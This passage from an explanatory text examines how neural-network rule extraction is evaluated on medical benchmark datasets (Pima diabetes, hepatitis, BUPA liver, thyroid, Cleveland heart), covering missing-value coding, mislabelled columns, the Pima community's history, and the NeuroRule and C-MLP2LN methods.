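These zeros also distort rules, because they satisfy every "at most" condition. In the rule above, the five women with no glucose value all count as having low glucose. The effect is small, since at most 16 women lack either of the two measurements. Without them, the rule's accuracy would be between 74.5% and 76.6%. The problem is serious for insulin. The lowest real value is 14, so a condition such as "insulin at most 10" appears to describe low insulin but selects exactly the 374 women whose insulin value is missing. If missing values were more common in one class of women, the condition could even improve accuracy, and a faithful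 extraction method would be right to report it.

Most careful users fill the gaps with the median, the middle value of those recorded. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues do this in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* before comparing networks with a diabetes protocol. The median recorded insulin value is 125, so 374 women are assigned that value. A rule with a threshold of 124 then counts all of them as high, while a rule with a threshold of 126 counts them all as low. The two thresholds are the same to a clinician, but they classify nearly half of the women differently in the filled-in data, and a small change in the training sample can make a method switch from one to the other.

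The threshold moves further if a researcher mistakenly computes the median before marking the zeros as missing. The zeros lower the median to about 30, so half the records get an insulin level that hardly any of the measured women had.

The most misleading shortcut is to fill each missing insulin value with the median for the woman's own class, using one number for those who developed diabetes and another for those who did not. The filled-in number then reveals her class. A method could classify all 374 women with missing values perfectly by recognising the two numbers, and if it were 75% accurate on the other 394, it would score 87% overall. This would not work in a clinic, because nobody knows a new patient's class in advance and so nobody could choose which number to fill in. An accuracy near 90% on Pima is a good reason to check how the researchers filled in the insulin column.

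Dropping incomplete records avoids inventing values but changes the group of patients. *SmartEdge* removed records with zeros for skin thickness, blood pressure or body mass index, which left 537 women, 179 of whom developed diabetes. Always answering "healthy" is right for 66.7% of them, 1.6 points more than in the full dataset, so part of any improvement comes from the deletion alone. Since only 394 women have an insulin value, at least 143 of the 537 still have a false zero for insulin. Removing those records too would leave at most 394 women and widen the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% to about 4.3 points, from about 3.1 with the full dataset.

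It is sometimes unclear how a researcher handled the zeros. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes keeping only records with nonzero values, yet reports 768 remaining records, the size of the whole dataset. Two papers that report results "on Pima" may have tested their rules on quite different data, so a difference of two or three points between them means very little unless they handled the zeros in the same way.

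### The community behind the data

The women in the dataset belong to the Gila River Indian Community. Its members call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People; Spanish colonists gave them the name "Pima." In *Digital Natives* (2017), the historian Joanna Radin traces how their medical records became a standard test for computer programs.

For centuries the Akimel O'odham farmed with canals fed by the Gila River. In the 1870s and 1880s, settlers upstream diverted the water. At the start of the twentieth century, a visiting anthropologist reported one case of diabetes in the community. Famine followed over the next decades, and the government responded with canned and processed food. Tribal members have blamed the loss of farming and the change in diet for the rise in diabetes, while some researchers have favoured a genetic explanation.

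In 1963, government researchers surveying arthritis were surprised to find a very high rate of diabetes. Two years later they began inviting every resident aged five or over to an examination about every two years. The study was planned for ten years but ran for more than forty, and it added a great deal to medical knowledge of type 2 diabetes. For most of that time the study was only observational. Its first large prevention programme came in the 1990s, after criticism that the participants had gained nothing directly. Radin reports no discernible fall in obesity or diabetes in the community by the turn of the century.

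Smith and colleagues chose this population partly because the reservation made it easy to identify and the study had followed it for so long. Once the data were in the UCI repository, programmers used them for purposes unrelated to medicine. Radin first came across them in conversation with a mathematician who was predicting manhole fires in New York. The repository's page for the dataset had nearly 260,000 views by March 2017. UCI has since withdrawn the entry, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes, but copies remain on Kaggle and other sites.

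Radin objects mainly that the participants agreed to take part in diabetes research but had no say in what happened to the records afterwards. In a 2009 ordinance on health research, the community found that researchers had worked in ways that did not respect the dignity of their subjects. Anyone proposing a study now has to state who will own the data and what control participants will have over its later use. The community's health committee did not answer Radin's requests for interviews, and she treats that silence as a legitimate refusal.

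The lack of names in the file protects individual women fairly well, but it does less for their community, which is named in the dataset's title and appears in thousands of papers only as an example of a disease. Even if reusing the file places no burden on the women, most of the reuse has not been aimed at helping the community. Radin recalls the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta complaining in 1995 that ready-made datasets let researchers publish dull papers about tiny improvements in accuracy. Saitta and Filippo Neri later argued that a system's users should take part in developing it. For a diabetes rule, those users would include the patients and clinicians at Gila River, who could have said whether a forecast was useful to them and what they would do with it.

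### Whether the rules carry over

A rule extracted from the Pima data, like the breast cancer rule, is right about a smaller share of the people it flags when diabetes is rarer in the population. *Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians* (1978) reported 26.5 new cases per 1,000 people per year, 19 times the rate in Rochester, Minnesota. That implies a rate in Rochester of about 1.4 per 1,000 per year, or 0.7% over five years.

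Among 10,000 people tested at a clinic in such a place, about 70 would develop diabetes. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the rule of Duch and colleagues would flag 28 of those 70, along with about 655 of the people who stayed healthy. Only 4% of the people flagged would develop the disease, compared with 77% in the dataset. This calculation is rough, because diabetes has become more common since 1978 and a population with lower glucose values would produce fewer false alarms, but no plausible correction would raise the figure to 77%.

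The dataset probably overstates the risk even for Gila River. The 1978 rate of 26.5 per 1,000 a year comes to about 12% over five years, while 34.9% of the women in the dataset developed diabetes. Much of the gap is due to age, since the 1978 rate includes children, who rarely developed the disease. The way Smith and colleagues selected the women may have widened the gap, because a woman who stayed healthy was included only if she came back for a test at least five years later.

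The thresholds may not transfer to other populations either. Where few people have a body mass index above 47, the rule's second condition rarely matters, and the rule depends almost entirely on glucose. Conditions on the pedigree function are even harder to reuse, because a clinic would need the formula and a detailed history of diabetes among the patient's parents, grandparents, siblings, aunts, uncles and cousins. *Predicting Type 2 Diabetes Using Logistic Regression and Machine Learning Approaches*, which fits two readable models to the Pima data, acknowledges that it is unknown whether such models are valid for people with other diets, lifestyles and genetic backgrounds.

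Researchers can find out by testing a finished model on a population it has never seen. *Generalizable Diabetes Risk Stratification via Hybrid Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports such a test in the reverse direction, with models trained on another dataset and applied to Pima without adjustment. This is a stricter test than cross-validation within one dataset. However, the researchers replaced Pima's zeros, which stand for missing values, with medians from the other dataset. This weakens the test somewhat, because nearly half of the women were assigned an insulin value typical of a different population.

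### Newer datasets and what their labels measure

Researchers now also use two much larger public datasets, and neither has the same kind of label as Pima. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues tested rules on all three in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026).

| | Pima | CDC Diabetes Health Indicators | Diabetes 130-US Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 768 | 253,680 | 101,766 |
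| Features | 8 | 21 | 47 |
| Source | Examinations of one community | US telephone survey, 2015 | Hospital admissions, 1999–2008 |
| A positive label means | Diabetes within five years | The person reports having diabetes | Readmission within 30 days |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 65% | 86% | 89% |

The CDC data come from a yearly survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them that they had diabetes, so the label records a diagnosis the person remembers. People with undiagnosed diabetes are labelled as healthy. A screening rule should find these people, but when it flags one of them, the prediction is counted as an error. People who seldom see a doctor are more likely to be undiagnosed, so a rule's condition on income or access to care may partly describe who gets tested.

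The survey has no glucose measurement. Its features include body mass index, age, high blood pressure, exercise and how people rate their own health. Interviewers recorded everything at once, so the order of events is unclear. A rule that predicts diabetes from poor general health may be accurate because diabetes made people's health poor, in which case the rule gives no early warning. With a quarter of a million records, the margin of error on a rule's accuracy is tiny, but that accuracy only measures how well the rule predicts what people say on the telephone.

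Every patient in the hospital dataset already had diabetes, so rules extracted from it can't detect the disease. They predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, which depends on the quality of care and circumstances at home as well as on the illness. *Multi-Labeled Classification of Demographic Attributes of Patients* (2015) uses the same records to predict patients' race and gender. It handles one gap in the data better than most Pima studies handle theirs. Where the doctor's specialty was absent, it entered "missing" as a separate value, so any rule that depended on the gap would include that word.

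A smaller dataset of Indian patients includes symptoms that Pima lacks, such as excessive hunger and blurred vision. *A Unified Three-Stage Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Detection, Subtype Discrimination* (2026) uses it as the main test and keeps Pima only for comparison with earlier work. The Indian dataset's label separates patients who have diabetes from those who don't, which is closer to what many people wrongly think Pima's label does. Rules based on symptoms are easy to read, but people often develop symptoms only once the disease is well established. The paper gives the size of the final dataset only as "N patients", so a reader can't calculate a margin of error.

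Lotfian Delouee and colleagues scored each rule by the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so calling everyone healthy would score only 0.5. Rules learned directly from the features averaged 0.62 on Pima, 0.53 on the CDC survey and 0.54 on the hospital data. Rules derived using a trained network averaged between 0.75 and 0.78 on all three. However, the team used test patients to work out which features mattered to each of these network-derived rules, which may have inflated the scores. On the same measure, the 25-year-old rule on glucose and body mass index scores 0.67 on the patients used to make it, and Smith and colleagues' 1988 network scored 0.76 on new patients.

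## The heart, liver and thyroid datasets

The Pima file records missing insulin tests as zero, and unless someone checks for this, an extracted rule can treat those zeros as real measurements. Four other medical datasets common in papers on rule extraction need similar checks, because in each of them a choice about how to record the data can end up in a rule as though it were a fact about patients.

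| | Hepatitis | BUPA | Thyroid | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 155 | 345 | 7,200 | 303 |
| Features | 19 | 5 blood tests | 21 | 13 |
| What the outcome records | Death or survival | Alcoholic drinks per day | Type of underactive thyroid, or none | Narrowed heart arteries |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | 79.4% | Depends on the cut-off | 92.6% | 54.1% |

### Hepatitis: a test that many patients lack

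Of the 155 hepatitis patients, 32 died. Duch lists a single rule, extracted from a network, that correctly classifies 149 of the 155 patients (96.1%). It predicts death for men aged 30 or over who had no antiviral drugs and whose "protime" was at most 50. The rule identifies 29 of the 32 deaths and wrongly predicts death for three survivors.

Protime is short for prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots, and 67 of the 155 patients have no value for it. Duch points out this gap, and he and his co-authors call such results useless in their 2001 paper. The counts show why. If a missing value fails the condition "at most 50", the rule classifies all 67 patients as survivors. Since the rule misses only three deaths, at most three of the 67 died, compared with at least 29 of the 88 patients who have a value. A missing value would then be a strong sign of survival, perhaps because doctors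 ordered the test mainly for sicker patients. If the software instead stored each missing value as a zero, as in the Pima file, all 67 patients would meet the condition.

The feature is named as a time, but the column presumably holds clotting activity as a percentage of normal, because the rule links death with low values. A damaged liver makes blood clot more slowly, so a time in seconds should be high in the sickest patients. The published wording of the rule is also uncertain, because the 2001 paper has "no fatigue" where Duch's later list has "no antivirals".

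Without protime, Duch's rules are right for 137 patients (88.4%), 14 more than if they predicted that everyone survives. One of these rules covers patients over 52 with bilirubin above 3.5. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that builds up when the liver fails, so a clinician could easily accept this as a sign of danger. The other rule covers patients aged 30 to 51 with "histology = yes" and no ascites, and it presumably also predicts death. But ascites, fluid in the abdomen, is a sign of advanced liver disease, so its absence should make survival more likely. Either the rule fits a quirk of a few patients, or someone swapped the codes for yes and no. We can't tell which from the rule's accuracy, because swapping the labels changes no prediction.

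### BUPA: a column that marks no illness

The BUPA liver disorders file describes 345 men. It records, for each man, five blood tests, the number of half-pint equivalents of alcohol he drank per day, and a seventh column called "selector", which is 1 or 2. No column records whether he had a liver disorder, and the real outcome variable is the number of drinks. BUPA's researchers created the selector to split the file into training and test sets, according to a warning now in the official description, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Liver Disorders* (1990). For years, many researchers took the selector as the diagnosis and trained networks to predict it. McDermott and Forsyth (2016) showed that this was a mistake; Forsyth had donated the data.

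The early documentation made the error easy to make. BUPA Medical Research's *BUPA liver disorders* (1990) describes the blood tests as sensitive to liver disorders, then says "drinks>5 is some sort of a selector" and refers readers to a software manual. In *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) write that "many highly-cited papers" used the wrong column, but do not say how many.

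Papers made this mistake both before and after McDermott and Forsyth corrected it in 2016. *Flexible combination of multiple diagnostic biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* (2015) divides the men into 145 cases and 200 controls. *Hybrid Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System for Diagnosing the Liver Disorders* (2019) still describes the selector as separating healthy people from ill ones. In a widely used copy of the data, SCI2S's *Liver Disorders (BUPA) data set*, the selector is the output and the task is to detect alcoholism. The number of drinks, which should be the outcome, is one of the inputs.

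Rules that predict the selector can look medically plausible. *Flexible combination* reports how well each measurement separates the two groups, using the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The highest value is 0.240, for gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, a liver enzyme that often rises with heavy drinking. Chance alone would typically give 0.1 or less in groups of this size, so BUPA's split was probably not random. A network therefore has a pattern to learn, and a method could extract the rule "if the enzyme is high, the liver is diseased". A clinician would find that rule plausible, even though the selector only records how someone divided the file.

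Some researchers avoided this error. *Cost-Sensitive Classification* (1995) ignored the selector and predicted whether a man had at least three drinks a day. *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (2020) follows McDermott and Forsyth and uses the same cut-off, with a model that learns rule-like combinations of conditions. Rules for this outcome could help a doctor recognise heavier drinking from a blood sample, but they don't diagnose liver disease, which has other causes and which many drinkers don't have. Accuracy at predicting the selector can't be compared with accuracy at predicting drinks, even though papers report both under the name "BUPA".

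### Thyroid: rules that match a definition

The thyroid dataset is much larger, with 3,772 patients for training and 3,428 for testing. It has three classes: primary hypothyroidism, compensated hypothyroidism and neither. Duch's optimised rules misclassify 22 of the test patients, an accuracy of 99.36%. A standard network misclassifies about 51, an accuracy of 98.5%.

A simpler version of the rules classifies a patient as having primary hypothyroidism if TSH is above 6.1 and FTI is below 65. TSH is the hormone that the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid, and FTI, the free thyroxine index, estimates how much of the thyroid's own hormone, thyroxine, is available to the body. The rules classify a patient as having compensated hypothyroidism if TSH is above 6, FTI is above 64, total thyroxine is below 149, and the patient neither takes thyroxine nor has had thyroid surgery.

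Doctors define the two conditions almost as the rules do. In primary hypothyroidism, the thyroid fails, so thyroid hormone is low and TSH is high. In the compensated form, high TSH keeps thyroid hormone within the normal range. Whoever labelled these patients almost certainly needed the hormone results to do so, so the rules very probably recover the definition used for the labels.

The accuracies support this reading, because thresholds can almost perfectly reproduce labels that follow sharp cut-offs, whereas a standard network has to approximate each cut-off with a smooth curve. CART, a program that grows decision trees directly from data, also scores 99.36%, so finding the thresholds didn't require a network. The dataset is still a useful check on an extraction method because the right answer is known, but success on it isn't evidence that the method can discover anything new. A harder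 test would remove the hormone columns and measure how well the method predicts the labels from the rest.

Despite their high accuracy, the optimised rules also have a dangerous gap. They classify a patient with an FTI below 64.27 as having primary hypothyroidism if TSH is above 30.48, or if TSH is between 6.02 and 29.53 and T3, another thyroid hormone, is below 23.22. A patient with a TSH of 30 and an FTI of 40 meets neither condition. The rule for compensated disease requires a higher FTI, so the ELSE rule classifies this severely hypothyroid patient as not hypothyroid. Few patients in the dataset can have had a TSH between 29.53 and 30.48, so the gap has almost no effect on accuracy, but a clinician reading the rules would quickly notice it.

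Only 250 of the 3,428 test patients have either form of the disease, so if all 22 errors were missed cases, sensitivity would be 91.2%. The units also need checking. Duch multiplied the file's hormone values by 1,000 to make the thresholds readable. This gives familiar numbers for TSH, but a T3 of 23.22 fits neither of the usual units, in which normal values are roughly 1 to 3 or 80 to 200. The file probably scales T3 differently, so that threshold needs converting before it can be compared with a laboratory report.

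### Cleveland: late tests and reversed labels

The Cleveland data come from 303 patients who had coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries after an injection of dye. In *International application of a new probability algorithm*, Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989) used these patients to derive a model of coronary disease and tested it on three other groups. Researchers normally use 13 of the 76 attributes in the raw records. The outcome is 0 for the 164 patients without disease and 1 to 4 for the other 139. Duch calls these numbers degrees of disease. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) matched them to the original study's counts of patients with one, two or three diseased vessels and with disease of the left main artery.

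Duch's rules for this dataset are 85.5% accurate overall and rely mainly on two features, "ca" and "thal". They classify a patient as healthy if ca is 0 and thal is 0 or 1, or if either feature is 0 and the chest pain code is not 2. They classify all other patients as sick.

The feature ca is the number of major heart vessels, from 0 to 3, in which fluoroscopy, a live X-ray, shows calcium. Calcium collects in diseased artery walls, so it is evidence of narrowing but not a measurement of it. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, extracts a rule from a network and describes ca as the number of vessels narrowed by more than half. If that were correct, the rule would be circular, because ca would be almost a copy of the outcome.

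Thal refers to a thallium scan. The patient receives a small dose of radioactive thallium, which heart muscle takes up from the blood, and a camera shows which areas take up too little. Low uptake both at rest and after exercise (a fixed defect) suggests a scar, while low uptake only after exercise (a reversible defect) suggests that a narrowed artery can't meet the extra demand. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) mistakenly calls the feature "thalassemia type", after an inherited blood disorder, which could lead a clinician applying the rule to order a blood test instead of a thallium scan.

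Both tests come late in a work-up. A family doctor deciding whether to refer someone with chest pain knows the patient's age, sex, symptoms and blood pressure, but doesn't have fluoroscopy or thallium scan results. By the time both results are available, a cardiologist already suspects heart disease, and every patient in this dataset went on to have angiography. Rules based on ca and thal might help decide who can avoid angiography. A fair evaluation of rules for referral would use only the features available to the family doctor, and would probably show lower accuracy.

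The most serious known error concerns chest pain, which the family doctor does know about. Pattabhi shows that the documentation lists the labels in reverse order. It gives code 1 as typical angina, 2 as atypical angina, 3 as non-anginal pain and 4 as asymptomatic, but code 4 means typical angina and code 1 means no pain. In the file, 72.9% of patients with code 4 have coronary disease, compared with 30.4% of those with code 1, so the documented labels make having no pain look like the worst sign.

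Part of the evidence is a formula that Detrano's group published in 1986, with pain numbered from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain. Its constant is −2.29 and its coefficient for pain is −1.10. When Pattabhi refitted the formula to the file, he got −7.77 and +1.10. Replacing pain with 5 − cp, where cp is the stored code, accounts for both changes:

−2.29 − 1.10 × (5 − cp) = −7.79 + 1.10 × cp

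The remaining difference of 0.02 is due to rounding. Records from the other three hospital groups agree. In the Budapest file, for example, 118 of the 123 patients with code 4 had all three classic features of angina: pain behind the breastbone, onset with exertion and relief with rest.

Reversing the labels changes what a rule means but not its accuracy, coverage, fidelity or stability, so no routine test would reveal the error. Pattabhi sampled papers that used SHAP, a method for measuring how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Of 32 papers that stated whether a type of pain raised or lowered the risk, 25 got the direction wrong, 22 of them because of the documentation. Nine of those 22 offered a medical reason for the backwards result; one claimed that asymptomatic chest pain is the most severe type. Pattabhi coded the papers alone, and his search required the word "asymptomatic",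 so the share of papers that got the direction wrong may be lower in the wider literature.

Leandro's rule has the same problem. It counts "not code 4" towards good health, and he reads this as having symptoms. With the corrected label, the condition means not having typical angina, which makes much more sense. Duch's "not 2" must come from another numbering, because codes 2 and 3 in the original file both mark low-risk groups. His code 2 is probably the original 4.

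Popular copies contain additional errors. One on Kaggle, with about 386,000 downloads, has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients, each appearing 3.4 times on average. This is far more repetition than in Wisconsin Original, and a method can score close to 100% on a random split by memorising alone. This copy also reverses the outcome labels, so a user who assumes that 1 means disease will get rules that classify sick patients as healthy.

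### A checklist for the documentation

Errors like these can persist long after someone has corrected them. Longjohn and colleagues describe a German credit dataset whose documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes of eight variables. A corrected version appeared in 2019, but the original has been widely used. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) finds that researchers tend to accept a repository's data and test set-ups "without critical reflection". The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026) reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies used two Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, that have almost no information about where the data came from or whether the patients were real.

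Before extracting rules, a researcher or clinician can work through these checks:

1. Trace the file to the study that collected the data, and compare the number of patients and the size of each class. If nobody can say who the patients were, don't use the file for a medical claim.
2. Find out what the outcome column records, who filled it in and when. If they used one of the features to decide the outcome, remove that feature or present the rules as recovering a definition.
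3. Look up the units and codes of every feature, then test them against a relationship that doctors already know. When a result contradicts settled medicine, suspect the data before looking for an explanation.
4. Count the missing values for each feature, separately for each class, and find out how the file stores them.
5. Count the duplicate rows, and keep all copies of a patient on the same side of any split.
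6. Write down when a clinic would have each measurement, and leave out those that arrive after the decision the rule is meant to support.
7. Report which copy of the data, which outcome column and which cut-off the rules use, so that a reader can repeat the checks.

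## Extracting rules from the weights and hidden units

Once the data are in order, a researcher can train a network and start extracting rules from it. For a decompositional method, the difficulty is that a hidden unit can output any value in a range, whereas a rule needs a few conditions that are either true or false. In the 1990s, Rudy Setiono and his colleagues at the National University of Singapore worked out a procedure for bridging that gap:

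1. Train the network with a penalty on its weights, so that unneeded weights shrink towards zero.
2. Remove connections for as long as the accuracy holds.
3. Group each hidden unit's outputs into a few values.
4. Write rules that lead from those values to the class.
5. Write rules that lead from the inputs to those values.
6. Substitute the input rules into the class rules, then delete contradictions and repeats.

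### Two units worked by hand

Suppose a unit receives three findings, a, b and c, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It fires when 3a + 3b + 0.2c is at least 2.

| a | b | Total without c | Total with c | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6.2 | Yes |

Finding c never changes the answer, so a researcher can delete its connection. The unit's rule is "a or b".

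If all three findings have a weight of 3 and the threshold rises to 5, one finding contributes too little (3), but any two contribute enough (6). The unit fires when at least 2 of the 3 findings are present, which is an M-of-N rule. Without that shorthand, the same condition would take three rules: "a and b", "a and c", and "b and c".

Deleting even a small weight can change a network's answers. If the threshold of the first unit were 3.1 instead of 2, finding a alone would give 3, too little to fire the unit, but a and c together would give 3.2 and fire it. The rule would again be "at least 2 of 3", and c would matter as much as a, although its weight is one-fifteenth the size. A pruning method therefore has to check whether a deletion changes the network's answers.

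### Training and pruning

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, set out the whole procedure. During training, each weight w adds a penalty to the network's error:

penalty = ε₁ × βw²/(1 + βw²) + ε₂ × w²

The researcher chooses the constants ε₁, ε₂ and β. The first part rises steeply for small weights and then levels off. With β = 10, the fraction is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 3. Reducing a weight from 3 to 2 therefore lowers the fraction by only about 0.01, while reducing one from 0.3 to zero lowers it by 0.47, so training favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. The second part keeps growing with the weight, which stops the strong connections from becoming very large. Larger values of ε₁ and ε₂ allow more pruning but reduce accuracy.

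NeuroRule's pruning test relies on a limit to how much deleting a connection can change the network's output. Inputs are 0 or 1, hidden units output values from −1 to 1, and output units use the logistic function. If a connection into a hidden unit has weight w, and the connection from that hidden unit to an output unit has weight v, deleting the first connection changes the hidden unit's output by at most |w| and the sum arriving at the output unit by at most |v × w|. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the final output changes by at most |v × w|/4.

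Suppose the network's output for every correctly classified patient is within 0.35 of the right answer, and the researcher will tolerate a further shift of 0.1. The researcher can then remove any connection for which |v × w| is at most 0.4. If v is 2 and w is 0.15, the product is 0.3 and removing the connection changes the output by at most 0.075. A patient with cancer whose output was 0.65 would still have an output of at least 0.575, which is on the correct side of 0.5.

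This guarantee covers one deletion at a time, and small shifts add up, so the program retrains the network after each round. If no connection passes the test, it deletes the connection with the smallest product and retrains anyway. It stops when accuracy falls below a level chosen in advance, which was 90% in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

Overall accuracy is a poor criterion for deciding when to stop pruning a diagnostic network. A network that is 90% accurate on Wisconsin Original makes about 70 errors, and if all of them were missed cancers, its sensitivity would be only 71%. A researcher who cares about missed cancers should stop pruning when sensitivity falls, even if accuracy is still high.

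### From hidden values to rules

After pruning, each hidden unit has few inputs but may still output hundreds of slightly different values. The program goes through the training cases one at a time, adding the unit's output to an existing group if it is close enough and starting a new group if it is not. With a maximum distance of 0.6, the values −0.98, −0.92, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.97 form three groups, with averages of −0.95, 0.08 and 0.97. The program then replaces each value with its group's average and rechecks the network's accuracy. If accuracy has dropped too far, it repeats the grouping with a smaller maximum distance.

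The grouping can depend on the order of the cases. If the values 0, 0.5 and 1 arrive in that order, they form two groups, because 1 is too far from the 0 that started the first group. If 0.5 arrives first, all three fall into one group. Shuffling the patients could therefore change the extracted rules even though their data are the same.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the remaining steps on artificial data, for which they know the right answer. They generated 1,000 imaginary people with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission and make of car. A person belongs to Group A in these cases:

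| Age | Salary |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

Lu and colleagues divided each numerical attribute into bands and gave the network yes-or-no inputs such as "salary at least 100,000". The network had 87 inputs (including a constant one for the biases), four hidden units and two outputs. They report 386 connections, although these units would give 356. Pruning left only 17 connections, seven inputs and three hidden units, and the network was still 96.3% accurate on the training data, to which they had added some noise.

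Grouping gave the first hidden unit three possible values, the second two and the third three, so there were 18 combinations to run through the output units. Five of the combinations led to Group A, and three rules cover them:

| Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any value | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 |

The next step is to describe these values in terms of the inputs. Hidden unit 2 is at 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40. Hidden unit 3 is at −1 when commission is zero, or when salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60. Substituting both descriptions into the top row of the table gives two candidate rules. One covers people under 40 with a salary below 100,000 and no commission. The other would apply only to someone both under 40 and at least 60, so the program deletes it.

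The same substitution for the other rows gives three more rules, and the four together match the true definition of Group A exactly. The condition "commission is zero" appears nowhere in that definition, but it is equivalent to a salary threshold because people in these data have no commission exactly when they earn at least 75,000. Medical data contain many such substitutes. For example, a condition on a drug may substitute for the diagnosis that led a doctor to prescribe it, and it would stop working in a hospital with different prescribing habits.

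Lu and colleagues compared their pruned networks with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, on eight artificial problems. The networks were more accurate on three problems, less accurate on four and tied on one, although Lu and colleagues write that rules from networks usually make fewer errors than trees. The networks had a clearer advantage in brevity. C4.5 needed 18 rules for the age and salary problem, and on a harder problem it produced a rule about the make of car, which had no effect on the true answer. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, found extracted rules comparable with those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length.

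In the harder problem, which added education level to age and salary, the pruned network was 92.9% accurate on new data. Of the five rules extracted from it, two were right for everyone they covered among 10,000 new people, but the weakest was right for only 78.3% of those it covered. A clinician should therefore ask for the accuracy of each rule as well as of the whole set, because a patient's result usually depends on a single rule.

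The researcher fixes the possible thresholds before training, which limits the rules that can be extracted from medical data. If the glucose bands in the Pima data ended at 140 and 160, no extracted rule could contain the threshold of 151. Narrower bands would allow it but would add inputs. Wisconsin Original would need 81 inputs for its nine scores if every step on each ten-point scale had its own input.

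The other limit is the number of inputs that remain for each hidden unit. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. For any hidden unit that still has too many inputs, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trains a small extra network to predict which of the unit's grouped values will occur. Setiono prunes this network in the same way and, if necessary, splits its hidden units too. This keeps each step small, but every extra network is another approximation of the original.

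### Setiono's breast cancer rules

Setiono applied the method to the Wisconsin breast cancer data in 1996. A second study, *Generating concise and accurate classification rules for breast cancer diagnosis* (Setiono, 2000), reported that simple preparation of the data made both the networks and their rules more accurate. Setiono selected the relevant features before training and removed the samples with missing values.

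Later comparisons commonly list the rules from 2000 at 98.1%. If that figure covers all 683 complete cases, the rules make 13 errors, compared with 36 errors on the full 699 for the two-condition rule on clump thickness and bare nuclei. The improvement is real, but part of it may come from leaving out the 16 incomplete cases. Only two of those cases are malignant, and the two-condition rule gives only 10 false positives in total, so they can account for at most 12 of its 36 errors. Without them, it would score up to 96.5%. The 98.1% figure also has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so it is too imprecise to distinguish Setiono's method from a rival at 97.5%.

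If Setiono selected the features in advance using all the patients, including those he later used for testing, the result would be too favourable. The effect is probably small for a dataset with only nine features, all of them already known to be informative, but it could be large for gene-expression data with thousands of features.

Peña-Reyes and Sipper found these results encouraging because the rules performed well and used few features, but they objected that such rules give the user no measure of confidence. A network output of 0.51 and one of 0.99 both become "malignant", so the clinician can't tell a borderline lump from an obvious one. Some of this information is easy to restore by printing beside each rule how many patients it covered and how many of them had cancer. However, two patients who satisfy the same rule would still get the same figure, even if one barely meets the threshold.

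Setiono and Liu also built NeuroLinear, which they demonstrated on heart disease. Each condition in its rules is a weighted sum of several measurements, such as "2 × age + blood pressure is above 250" (an invented example). One such condition can replace a series of thresholds on single measurements, so the rule set is much shorter. But a clinician can no longer judge age and blood pressure separately, and a condition with six or seven terms is almost as hard to check as the hidden unit it came from.

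### Pushing weights to −1, 0 or 1

Pruning in NeuroRule removes weak connections but leaves the others with awkward values such as 2.37. C-MLP2LN, the method behind many of the rules that Duch and his colleagues published, tries to make the remaining weights simple too. Besides an ordinary penalty on large weights, it adds to the error a term proportional to

w² × (w − 1)² × (w + 1)²

This term is zero when w is −1, 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at about 0.58, so it pushes weights below that peak down toward 0 and weights above it up toward 1. Researchers strengthen the term gradually, because forcing weights to whole numbers too early may fix them at the wrong values.

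A unit whose weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1 is easy to read. If the weights for a, b and c are 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit fires only when a and b are present and c is absent. If all three weights are 1 and the threshold is the same, it fires when at least two of the three are present. However, the restriction prevents any finding from counting twice as much as another. A single unit with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2 can represent "a, or both b and c", but under the restriction the network needs one unit for "a" and another for "b and c".

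C-MLP2LN also learns the thresholds on measurements, whereas NeuroRule uses bands fixed in advance. Extra units mark the edges of an interval, such as a glucose range, and training gradually steepens these edges from smooth transitions into sharp cut-offs. A rule can therefore use a value such as 151 that nobody specified beforehand.

One constructive method starts with a single hidden unit for a class, rather than pruning a large network, and adds another only if it covers enough of the remaining patients. The earliest rules are therefore the most general, and later rules deal with exceptions. Adding more units makes the rule set longer and reduces errors on the training patients, though perhaps not on new ones.

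### Splitting on yes-or-no features first

Many medical records mix yes-or-no facts, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain, with numerical measurements. In 2008, Setiono, Bart Baesens and Christophe Mues designed Re-RX (recursive rule extraction) for such data. It trains and prunes a network, then grows a decision tree from the patients the network classified correctly, using only the discrete features left after pruning.

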